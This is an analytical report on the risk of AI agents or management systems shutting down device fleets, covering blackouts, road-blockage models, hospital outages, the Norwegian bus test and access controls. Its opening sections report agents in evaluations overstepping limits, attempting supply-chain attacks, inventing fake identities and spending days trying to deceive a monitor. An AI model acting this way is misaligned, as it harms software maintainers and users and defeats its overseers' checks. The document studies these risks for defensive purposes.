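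In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Companies build open-source code into their own products, so a successful insertion could reach fleets of devices through a genuine update. AISI had set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agents to conclude that they had no permitted way to succeed. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI notes that the instructions put several systems off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

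AISI used simulated targets instead of real ones in its next set of tests. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's safety report on Astra describes independent tests in which the model targeted simulated maintainers of open-source projects and created fake identities, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the security company Socket. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model still broke the limits in a minority of cases when its instructions spelled them out.

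| Tests | Models | Safeguards off or reduced | Real or simulated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Mostly an unreleased research model, some GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's cyber classifiers | Real attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
| AISI, July 2026, published in August | Seven, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers; internet access open | Simulated network, but unauthorised actions against real targets | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
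| AISI, published in September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier OpenAI models | AISI's summary does not say | Simulated | Astra attempted attacks more often than the earlier models |

### Why copies of one model differ from a team of administrators

Suppose 100 administrators each look after 1,000 devices, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a confusing instruction and wiping them all. If their mistakes are independent, on average one administrator gets it wrong and the organisation loses 1,000 devices. The chance that all 100 make the mistake is effectively zero. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead, with the same 1% chance of error but all reading the instruction the same way, the average loss is still 1,000 devices, but there is a 1% chance of losing all 100,000.

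Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. They see different information, and their answers vary partly at random. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in about four runs out of five. Agents that could communicate behaved much more alike. When one agent at OpenAI confirmed a way into Hugging Face's servers, participation on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* notes that at least one agent considered the activity malicious and refused. The two sets of tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that separating copies from one another helps somewhat.

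The agents also shared a mistaken belief. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks, and submitting them would have earned a perfect score. But because of a published paper they had read about ExploitGym, they expected a checker to go through their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this checker, which OpenAI wasn't using. People can share a false belief too, but in a group of that size somebody would probably have tried submitting the correct answers.

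Copies of an AI system can do harm just by working at the same time. On 4 July, before the attack, the agents sent so much traffic through OpenAI's package store that it had an outage. Copies can also organise themselves quickly. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents understand very terse messages immediately, possibly because the agents were running on the same or similar models.

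Like copies of a model, human administrators aren't fully independent of one another. They take the same courses and follow the same advice from suppliers, and a bad instruction from a manager can mislead all of them. But they read the instruction at different times, and some will ask a colleague before acting on it. A hundred copies of a model could all carry it out before anyone questioned it.

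### What tests with reduced safeguards can show

OpenAI has said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were research systems with reduced safeguards (Homeland Security Newswire, *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*). Willison (2026) likewise described the July incident at AISI as an accident during an evaluation with the safety filters off. On this view, the tests show what a model can do without its protections, and customers don't use it that way. AISI largely accepts this, and says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

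The sceptics are right that test rates, such as Mythos 5's one run in five, don't give the chance that an agent at work in a company will go wrong. Even the ranking of models depends on the test. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket, but the order was reversed in AISI's simulations. Reassuring results are also limited to the tests that produced them. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

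The objection is weaker for some of the other dangers. The systems that handled Yue's inbox, Lemkin's database and Cline's bug reports were ordinary products in ordinary use. The missing filters also matter more for some routes to authority than for others. Cyber classifiers look for hacking, so they could well stop an agent trying to break into a management system. An agent that already had an administrator's account would only need to send a wipe command, which looks the same whether the reason is good or bad.

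## How many people could be harmed, and how fast?

If an AI agent shut down an entire fleet, it might directly harm people whose own devices stopped at a dangerous moment, such as drivers on a motorway or patients on home ventilators. It might also indirectly harm other people if the stopped devices blocked or overloaded something they needed, as when an ambulance can't get past disabled cars. Direct harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of devices stopped, while indirect harm can stay close to zero up to a certain number and then rise steeply.

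No AI system is known to have chosen to cause a mass shutdown, so estimates have to come from models and from events in which people lost the use of similar things for other reasons.

### Estimating direct harm

A simple estimate multiplies three quantities:

expected injuries = devices reached × share in critical use × chance of injury before function returns

Suppose, with invented figures, that a command reaches 100,000 devices, that 1% of them are in critical use, and that each person relying on one of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury before it works again. On average, one person would be injured (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001). If the injuries are independent, there is still about a 37% chance that nobody is hurt.

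The number of people injured depends on how many devices are disabled, what share of them are in critical use, and how likely each failure in critical use is to injure someone. The number of devices is usually the easiest to find out, but the other two factors matter just as much. If a command disabled 100,000 devices, 10% of them were in critical use, and the chance of injury for each of those was 1 in 100, about 100 people would be injured.

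There are few real figures for the share of devices in critical use. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6% of New York households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and nearly 17% do in some neighbourhoods. The share of households in danger at any moment is probably far lower, since some equipment has batteries and much of it isn't needed continuously.

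The share also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. For a moving car, most of the danger comes in the first few seconds. For locked phones, an estimate has to count everyone who will need to call for help before the phones work again, because very few people are calling an ambulance at any given moment, but many more will need one over the next ten hours.

The chance of injury is harder to estimate. At least 100 driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, and police reported no injuries. By a common statistical rule of thumb, 100 stops without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 3%. If 100,000 similar cars stopped in traffic, the Wuhan figures would be consistent with anything from no injuries to about 3,000.

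The product is also accurate only if each user's risk stays the same however many devices stop. Someone whose phone has locked can normally borrow another, but not if every phone in the building has locked too. Each user's chance of injury may therefore rise with the number of devices that stop, and the product would then be too low for the largest shutdowns.

### When do stopped cars block a road?

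Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, modelled what would happen to traffic if many connected cars suddenly stopped where they were. They did not examine how an attacker might do this, and they chose the stopped cars at random.

On a two-lane road, two stopped cars can form a barrier without being exactly level, because a driver weaving between them needs room for a whole car. The model allows 7 metres for each car, including a little space around it. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes therefore block the road if their centres are less than 14 metres apart along it. The chance of a complete blockage is:

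P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L × ρ)^ℓ)

| Symbol | Meaning | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Length of the road | 1 km | 1 km |
| ℓ | Number of lanes | 2 | 2 |
| ρ | Stopped cars per km in each lane | 6 | 3 |
| s | Smallest distance between the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes that lets another car through | 14 m | 14 m |
| P | Chance that the road is completely blocked | 64% | 22% |

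In the first example, s/L is 0.014. The chance that one particular car in the left lane and one in the right lane are close enough to block the road is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8%. Six stopped cars in each lane make 36 such pairs. The chance that every pair leaves a gap is 0.972 to the power of 36, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 64%. Vivek and colleagues put the figure at about 60%, and note that six cars per kilometre is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

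The second example has half as many stopped cars but only a quarter as many pairs, nine instead of 36, so the chance of a blockage falls to 22%. With 12 stopped cars in each lane, there are 144 pairs and the chance is 98%. The chance rises so abruptly because the number of possible barriers grows much faster than the number of stopped cars. On a three-lane road, doubling the stopped cars multiplies the possible barriers by eight. One stopped car is enough to block a single-lane road.

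Physicists call this percolation, in which scattered obstacles happen to join into a barrier across the whole system. It differs from an ordinary traffic jam, which builds gradually as cars arrive. In simulations of a three-lane road, traffic either kept moving at a much lower rate or stopped completely, with almost nothing in between. About 85% of the runs ended in a complete stop, but this isn't the probability of gridlock in a real event, because the runs covered everything from no disabled cars to all of them.

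The formula assumes that cars are spread evenly at random along the road, with equal numbers in each lane, and that each stops dead in its lane. It ignores junctions and treats the pairs as independent, although one badly placed car belongs to several pairs. These simplifications don't seem to matter much. The formula closely matched the simulations, and it also held up when the researchers marked some cars as disabled in a US government dataset of real drivers' recorded positions. These tests are good evidence that the geometry is right, but they didn't cover how drivers, police and tow trucks would respond.

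### From one blocked road to a divided city

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan, closing each street at random according to its chance of blockage. With about 10 stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, only small pieces of the street network were cut off, and people could still reach a hospital from nearly anywhere. At about 13, the network split into parts of comparable size, and beyond that point access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. At about 20, almost every road was blocked.

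The threshold of 13 corresponds to about 30% of all vehicles in moderate traffic. Far fewer stopped cars could still cause serious local trouble. With 2,500 scattered across Manhattan, more than 95% of the roads stayed open, but in one random run they blocked over 70% of the roads in one neighbourhood.

The steep rise also means that dividing cars among separate networks helps more than one might expect. If a city had 20 networks, each handling 5% of its connected vehicles, the researchers estimate that a breach of any one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city. On the example road, a twentieth as many stopped cars would make a blockage roughly 250 times less likely, reducing the chance from 64% to about 0.25%. Even if all 20 networks failed on different days, with crews clearing the road each time, the chance of any blockage would be only about 5%.

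This only works if the networks can't fail together. If all 20 got their software from the same update service, or one AI system had an administrator account on each, they could all be shut down at once.

The citywide results are less certain than those for a single road. The model leaves out towing, repair, and people pushing cars aside or driving around them on the pavement, so it probably overestimates how long roads would stay closed. But it also leaves out collisions, which would injure people and create more obstacles. No event of this size has occurred to test the model against. New York's accident records show at most about 30 accidents at once, and the Wuhan stoppage involved only about a hundred cars across a very large city.

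*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2021), a later study, models how queues would back up into neighbouring roads and fill those in turn after the first roads close. Using trip data from mobile phone records, it estimated that stationary cars would fill half of Boston's road space in two to four hours.

That figure is for an unfavourable pattern of initial blockages, with drivers still setting out at the normal rate and keeping to their usual routes. Many would instead hear the news and stay at home. Two to four hours would also give crews some time to clear lanes, although the queues would slow the tow trucks. Together, the two models suggest that a mass stoppage could cut off some streets immediately, while most of the congestion would build up over the following hours.

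### What did US hospitals lose in the CrowdStrike outage?

The best measurements of a real mass shutdown come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays, when CrowdStrike released its faulty update. They could therefore compare what followed with two weeks of normal readings from before the update (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

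Researchers found disruptions during the 19 July outage at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with usable data, or 34%. One of their two methods checked whether outside software could still connect to hospitals' patient record systems. This check failed about six times a day before the outage and 128 times on the day itself, so it is unlikely that the researchers were mostly counting ordinary faults.

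Researchers then examined 1,098 disrupted services to work out what each was for. They classed 239, or about 22%, as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading patient records. More than half were either unrelated to patient care, such as donation pages, or services the researchers could not identify. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

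The outage may have harmed some patients, but the study measured lost technology, so it can't be used to estimate how many. Tully and colleagues scanned from outside and couldn't tell whether doctors had another way to see a patient's records. Most of their data also came from hospitals that used record software from one company, Epic. They cite evidence that unplanned switches to backup procedures increase the risk of medical errors, but say there is little general data on what happens to patients.

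Harm can also reach hospitals whose computers still work. When one hospital turns ambulances away, its neighbours have to take the patients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023) reported such effects at nearby hospitals that hadn't been attacked. It also describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, which infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and led to diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer treatment.

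### How many people die in large blackouts?

Blackouts provide the most direct evidence on deaths. They stop many devices at once, and researchers can compare the number of people who died with the number normally expected. The difference, called excess deaths, includes deaths that nobody connected with the blackout at the time.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for around ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates how many people would have died that week if the power had stayed on. It uses a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, adjusting for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19.

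In Spain, an estimated 167 more people died than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after it (95% credible interval 28 to 300). Spain had officially confirmed only seven deaths from the blackout. Deaths showed little sign of rising on the day itself, and women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the excess deaths. Portugal had no clear excess.

Over the full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72 excess deaths, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. The estimate may have fallen because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because the extra days added statistical noise.

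A Spanish team reached a similar figure but was more cautious about the cause. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's routine monitoring system to estimate 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from −35 to 330, which includes zero. The result ranked twelfth out of 162 three-day periods at the same time of year, so excesses of this size evidently happen without a blackout.

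The two studies count largely the same deaths, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Their results also differ on who was most at risk. García-García and colleagues found the largest increase among people aged 65 to 84. The blackout probably caused some deaths beyond the official count, perhaps more than a hundred, but the effect is close to the limit of what daily death figures can detect.

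The evidence from New York is stronger. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) examines the blackout of 14–15 August 2003 using the city's death records from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather, season and long-term trends. It estimates that accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, making about 90 excess deaths in all. The confidence interval for accidental deaths is wide, from 28% to 287%, but the one for deaths from disease is narrower, from 12% to 41%, and well above zero.

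Some of the harm in New York was direct. Prezant, Clair and colleagues, in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, found that respiratory device failures contributed to a rise in emergency calls and hospital visits. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* mentions possible indirect causes, such as slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of getting around without lifts or the subway.

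Very frail people seem especially vulnerable. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma, deaths within seven days were roughly 25% higher among residents of Florida nursing homes that had lost power than among residents of those that had not. Evidence from Tokyo is mixed. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a rise of about 11% in deaths after a typhoon cut power there in 2019, whereas *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that outages in the Tokyo area had little effect on mortality. Storms can also kill people in other ways, which makes the effect of losing power harder to isolate.

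The estimates are roughly four deaths per million people in Spain and eleven per million in New York City. The toll from a mass shutdown could be lower than from a blackout, which stops almost everything that lacks a battery or generator. A fleet often contains only one kind of device, so people have more alternatives. But the toll could also be higher, because erased or damaged devices could cause harm for much longer than a blackout, after which most devices work again as soon as the power returns.

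### Could a shutdown of solar inverters cause a blackout?

Switching off the solar inverter in one house rarely endangers anyone. But a manufacturer may be able to switch off enough inverters remotely to disturb the grid, which could also cut power to people without solar panels.

The most detailed public estimate is in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the trade association SolarPower Europe commissioned from DNV, an engineering and certification company. DNV combined sales data with simulations on models supplied by Europe's grid operators, and concluded that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts could have "significant implications" for the European grid. If a typical home inverter handles 5 kilowatts, 3 gigawatts is the combined capacity of the inverters in 600,000 homes.

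DNV estimated how much capacity each manufacturer could control from inverter shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023, because it had no records of how many inverters each one can control. It assumed that each manufacturer could reach 70% of its devices, directly or through software updates. On that basis, 13 manufacturers could each control more than 5 gigawatts, and seven of these more than 10. These totals are capacity, and the power that panels produce at any moment is usually much lower.

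The 3-gigawatt figure is difficult to check because the public version leaves out the scenarios and detailed results for security reasons. Switching off 3 gigawatts of solar power alone would probably not cause a collapse. In 2023 the European grid suddenly lost 2.66 gigawatts when two French nuclear plants tripped, and its frequency fell only slightly, from the usual 50 hertz to about 49.88. The scenarios that worried DNV involved abrupt changes in voltage as well as lost generation, and DNV says the grid's ability to correct these is uncertain.

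Other experts put the danger point higher. DW's *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (2025) reports that an attacker would need to control 6 to 10 gigawatts to have a serious impact. On DNV's assumptions, seven manufacturers exceed even 10 gigawatts, so the disagreement probably matters less than the 70% assumption. If that share were much lower, several manufacturers would fall below the danger point.

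SolarPower Europe recommends restricting remote control from outside the EU, which could benefit its European members, but a solar association also has reasons not to exaggerate the risks of solar power. The report notes no significant attacks on solar infrastructure so far. Its estimate is about grid stability, so using it to estimate deaths would also require guessing the size and length of the resulting blackout.

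### Minutes to stop, days to restore

The Stryker attack disabled, on average, more than 4,000 devices for every ten minutes it continued. Once devices have stopped, the harm depends on how long people have to manage without them. If each user's risk builds steadily over time, halving the time to restore the devices prevents as much harm as halving the number that stop.

The risk often stays low for a while and then rises, because people have reserves. A hospital can work on paper for a few hours, and most people have some medicine at home. Suppose a home ventilator has a four-hour battery. Its user can get through a three-hour power outage without help, but in a ten-hour outage they need another power source or an ambulance. If thousands of people run out of power at once, the ambulance service may not be able to help them all.

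Accidents and blackouts often end before such reserves run out. Mainland Spain's grid was meeting about 99% of demand again by 7 a.m. on the day after the blackout, according to Konstantinoudis and Riou, and most hospital services recovered from the CrowdStrike outage within six hours. Deliberate attacks tend to disrupt services for much longer. Hospitals forced onto backup procedures by a successful attack use them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage. Few emergency arrangements can last that long without some loss of care.

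### What separates mass inconvenience from mass casualties?

The number of devices disabled is, on its own, a poor guide to how many people would be harmed. The Stryker attack disabled tens of thousands of devices without any known deaths, because most were office computers and phones. Shutting down a few hundred home ventilators could be far more dangerous if it happened without warning and the users had no backup.

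A shutdown is likely to be only an inconvenience if the devices stop safely, people have another way to do what they need, and the devices work again before people's reserves run out. Casualties become much more likely when people depend on the devices to breathe, are travelling in them at speed, or can't be reached by help. On roads and power grids, a shutdown that is harmless at one size can affect an entire city at two or three times that size.

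An AI system with authority over several fleets could cause more harm by stopping them all at once. People whose cars had stopped might also be unable to phone for help, and hospitals might lose their computers just as more patients arrived. Adding up separate estimates for each fleet would understate this harm, because each estimate assumes that the other fleets still work. There is no public evidence that any AI system has such wide authority today.

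## Can a device be built so that a remote shutdown does not endanger its user?

A device can often be built to protect its user from a remote shutdown, at least for the first dangerous minutes. The client software on a device normally carries out any genuine command, whoever sent it, but a manufacturer can build in limits that apply to every sender. For example, a car can ignore a stop command while it is moving. Such limits can prevent crashes and interrupted treatment, but they help much less if the user then has to go without the device for a week.

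### The safest way to stop depends on the device

A parked car can usually be disabled safely by preventing it from starting. A moving car that suddenly loses power can stop in front of other traffic, and may lose power assistance for its steering and brakes before it stops, so the driver needs the steering and brakes to keep working until the car is off the road. A ventilator cannot safely stop while a patient depends on it. IEC 60601-1, the international safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires manufacturers to identify each device's "essential performance", meaning the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a ventilator, these include delivering breaths.

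| Device | Safest response to a shutdown command | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Does not start | Stranding someone in a remote place |
| Moving car with a driver | Keeps running until the driver has parked | Sudden loss of power in traffic |
| Driverless taxi | Leaves the traffic, stops and lets passengers out | Stopping in a live lane |
| Ventilator in use | Keeps running and alerts a carer | Any interruption |
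| Phone | Locks but still makes emergency calls | Blocking a call for help |
| Solar inverter | Disconnects from the grid | Many inverters disconnecting at once |

Engineers call a device fail-safe if it responds to a fault by stopping safely, and fail-operational if it keeps working, perhaps with reduced function. Solar inverters are fail-safe. They disconnect when the grid loses power, because they could otherwise electrify a line that repair crews believe is dead.

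Even so, a response that is safe for one device can be dangerous when many devices do it at once. Germany once required solar inverters to switch off as soon as the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. As solar power grew, grid operators realised that this rule could remove several gigawatts of supply at once. Germany then had hundreds of thousands of systems adjusted to reduce their output gradually or switch off at different frequencies.

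Automated cars need a response between stopping abruptly and driving on. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while a driver stays ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally after at least ten seconds. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule covers, stopping at that rate takes about nine seconds and 160 metres. But the rule allows the car to stop in its own lane, so a car could comply and still block traffic as the Wuhan taxis did.

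Britain is drafting safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which would have to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents. A careful driver whose car was failing would try to get off the road before stopping, so this standard could demand more than Regulation 157. The full British framework isn't due until the second half of 2027.

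### What can the device do when a command arrives?

The simplest protection is for the device to ignore a shutdown command while stopping would be dangerous. The ignition box in the Texas case worked this way, since it couldn't stop a running car. General Motors says its OnStar service can block a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idle speed while preserving its brakes and steering, according to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*. Blocking the restart is safer, because a car slowed to idle speed on a motorway endangers the drivers behind it.

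This protection only works if the device can detect the danger. A car can measure its speed, and a ventilator can detect whether someone is breathing through it. A phone can't predict when its owner will need an ambulance, so it must always allow emergency calls, as India's new rules for lenders require.

The central system also must not be able to change the check. If an over-the-air update can rewrite the software that ignores stop commands, anyone who controls the updates can remove the protection. Keeping the check on a separate chip that accepts changes only through a cable would make this much harder.

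Warnings and delays give people time to act. A driver who learns that the car won't restart after its next stop can go home first. A delay also lets the organisation cancel a command, if the delay is long enough for it to notice and respond. If Stryker's laptops had displayed a one-hour warning before erasing themselves, employees could have raised the alarm before any laptop lost its data. A delay would help less against a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, because nobody sees the fault until some computers install the update, so making every computer wait two hours would only postpone the crashes.

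A local override is a control on the device that lets its user keep or restore function without the central system. Under Regulation 157, a driver can take back control with the steering wheel. A driverless taxi may have no steering wheel within the passenger's reach, but it can at least have a door that opens by hand.

Some devices avoid the problem by working without a connection, as Stryker's defibrillators did when the company's network failed. Knox Guard's offline lock instead locks a device that has been offline for a set time, which may suit a lender but would be dangerous in a ventilator.

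Finally, a device can restore its own earlier software. Many Android phones keep two copies of the operating system and install each update on the copy not in use. If the phone can't start from the new version, it automatically goes back to the old one. UN vehicle rules also require updates to be recoverable, according to *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026), the Singapore Ministry of Transport's reply to parliamentary questions.

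Restoring old software helps more with accidents than with deliberate shutdowns. A phone that starts normally and then carries out a genuine lock command has no failed update to reverse. Old versions may also contain security flaws that later updates fixed, so manufacturers often prevent devices from going back to them.

### Ruter's bus test in a Norwegian mine

In August 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus, tested two electric buses in a disused mine in Sandvika, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether anyone could spy through the cameras, and whether the manufacturer's access for updates and diagnostics could affect how the bus ran.

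The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, so Ruter found it less interesting. The Yutong could, and its manufacturer could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that nobody could drive the bus remotely.

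Experts also found security flaws in a Chinese update platform whose customers included Yutong. The provider has since fixed them. Such flaws might let an outsider in by the same route the manufacturer uses.

Ruter published its results on 28 October 2025, and the news quickly spread across Europe, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*. Some coverage went further than the evidence. The Associated Press wrote that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off, but Ruter had described a route to the controls and reported no shutdown. The test also compared a new bus with an older one, so it is weak evidence on whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that the new Mercedes eIntouro also receives over-the-air updates.

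Yutong said it was technically impossible to control or deactivate its buses remotely. According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*, the company said the unit that handles the bus's data connection had no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking. It also said updates needed the operator's explicit approval and affected only comfort functions, screens and diagnostic software.

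The two companies may partly have been talking about different things. Ruter was concerned about the battery and power supply, and a bus without power can't move even if nobody has touched its motor controls. But Yutong's claim that deactivation is impossible contradicts Ruter's conclusion. Ruter had examined a bus, and according to OKDIARIO, it said Yutong's comments before publication had not changed the report's main technical findings. This makes Ruter more credible on whether the connection exists. Without a demonstration, it is less certain that a stop command would work.

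Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, said in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) that Yutong could not change or slow a bus without the owner's involvement. Pelican said that British buses didn't receive over-the-air updates, and that under a procedure it had introduced earlier that year, its staff installed updates in person after getting written permission. These protections are useful, but a procedure restricts what people are allowed to do, and a company can change it more easily than it can change the bus.

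Ruter could isolate the bus by closing a single route, because the bus's systems were only loosely integrated and its critical functions connected to the outside world only through that route. Ruter began developing firewalls to keep control local, and a way to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. It also planned stricter security requirements for future purchases. Ruter wanted to act before a new generation of buses arrived that would be more integrated and harder to protect.

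Delaying an update may be more useful than inspecting it, because a manufacturer's update can be hard to read and a harmful instruction may look like ordinary code. If Ruter's buses receive an update a few days after everyone else's, Ruter may hear about a problem in time to block the update. None of these measures settles what a moving bus should do if a stop command gets through, and Ruter's statement doesn't say whether the Yutong would ignore the command, slow down gradually or lose power at once.

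### What governments concluded afterwards

Denmark's civil protection agency wrote to Movia, the transport company for Copenhagen and eastern Denmark, on 3 September 2025, before Ruter published. In the letter, which appears in Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), the agency said it knew of no case of an electric bus being remotely deactivated. But it advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component shared by many buses could expose some or all of its fleet to attack, whoever had made the buses. Yutong had built 262 of the 613 electric buses in Movia's daily service.

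The consultancy EY later found no documented reason for Movia to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, so its review can't resolve the dispute between Ruter and Yutong.

Britain's conclusion is less clear. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, wrote that a British investigation had ended on 3 January 2026 and found, as Ruter had, that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible. But Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026) records an MP asking in late March when officials would finish, and the minister declining to disclose anything before updating a parliamentary committee. The Transport Secretary wrote to that committee on 22 May. According to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary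 of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), she considered the risk managed, partly because updates were installed in workshops rather than remotely. England had just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of its total.

Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) published the most detailed risk assessment in August 2026, as part of *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, a consultation on buying buses. It found that a supplier's direct access could affect how a vehicle works, and that this applied to modern buses in general, not only to Chinese or electric ones. It also cites the Norwegian security service's view that Chinese actors are unlikely to attack their own country's vehicle brands. The ministry was more worried about dependence on a few suppliers, since an attack on one of them could put a large part of the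 country's buses out of action.

Buying from more suppliers limits how many buses one failure can stop, but it doesn't make any single bus safer. The ministry admitted that it knew too little to judge technical changes to the vehicles. In May it had asked the national road authority to study whether buses could run for long periods without a network connection, and how to protect their propulsion systems from interference. The assignment, Samferdselsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), requires the results by 1 February 2027.

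### Wouldn't this help thieves and delay urgent repairs?

An override or delay that protects a user can also help a thief. Pelican says that an operator who dislikes the data connection can unplug the SIM card without affecting how the bus drives. A thief could presumably do the same, and the owner then couldn't send the bus a command. Similarly, a stolen laptop that waits an hour before erasing itself gives the thief an hour to try to read it.

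Closing a device to remote commands can also block remote repairs. Singapore, which has one of the stricter arrangements, allows changes to its electric buses' software only at the depot, through a cable, after the transport authority has approved them. But it seems to regard this arrangement as temporary. Its transport ministry says over-the-air updates are necessary to fix security flaws promptly, and is studying how to introduce them safely.

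Replacing remote updates with wired ones is much more realistic for buses than for cars or phones. If each update took half an hour, England's 600 Yutong buses would need about 300 hours of work, which depots could fit in while the buses were parked overnight. A million private cars would need 500,000 hours, and their owners would have to bring them in.

The conflict with theft prevention is easier to reduce, because users in danger usually need less from a device than a thief wants. A locked phone that can still call an ambulance is worth little to a thief. A car that finishes its journey but won't start again protects the driver, although a thief may get some distance before stopping. An organisation that loses a laptop can lock it immediately to protect the data and erase it later, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Delays can also hinder thieves. Apple's Stolen Device Protection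 can make someone wait an hour before changing the account password on an iPhone away from its usual places.

Separating the power to fix a device from the power to stop it helps protect the user. A car can download an update at any time but install it only when parked and with the owner's consent, keeping the old version in case the new one fails. A ventilator can wait to install one until no patient is attached. The separation is never complete, because a genuine update could contain an instruction to stop. A safety check that ordinary updates can't alter would still prevent the car from losing power on the road.

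Urgent safety repairs are the hardest case. If a car's braking software has a fault, some owners may put off the update for weeks and keep driving with bad brakes. The manufacturer could reasonably set a deadline after which the car installs the update the next time it is parked, whether or not the owner has agreed. That would fix the brakes sooner, but it would also let the manufacturer, or anyone who had taken over its update service, disable parked cars without their owners' consent.

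## How can access limits keep one account from disabling a whole fleet?

A device's own checks can't prevent a mass shutdown, because a car that ignores a stop command on the motorway will still obey it once parked. Access limits apply earlier, in the management system, by restricting what any one account can order. The two most useful are probably two-person approval, which requires a second authorised person to accept a command before it runs, and a rate cap, which limits how many devices a command can affect in a given time. Neither limit protects the fleet if the restricted account can change that limit.

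These limits work the same way whether an administrator, an intruder or an AI agent is using the account. This is an advantage because the management system often can't distinguish between them.

### What did CISA advise after the Stryker attack?

On 18 March 2026, a week after attackers wiped Stryker's devices, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to give each administrative role only the permissions it needs for daily work, require phishing-resistant sign-in, and require a second administrative account to approve high-impact changes such as wiping devices. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the advice. Most of it concerns Microsoft Intune, but CISA says the principles apply to other management systems.

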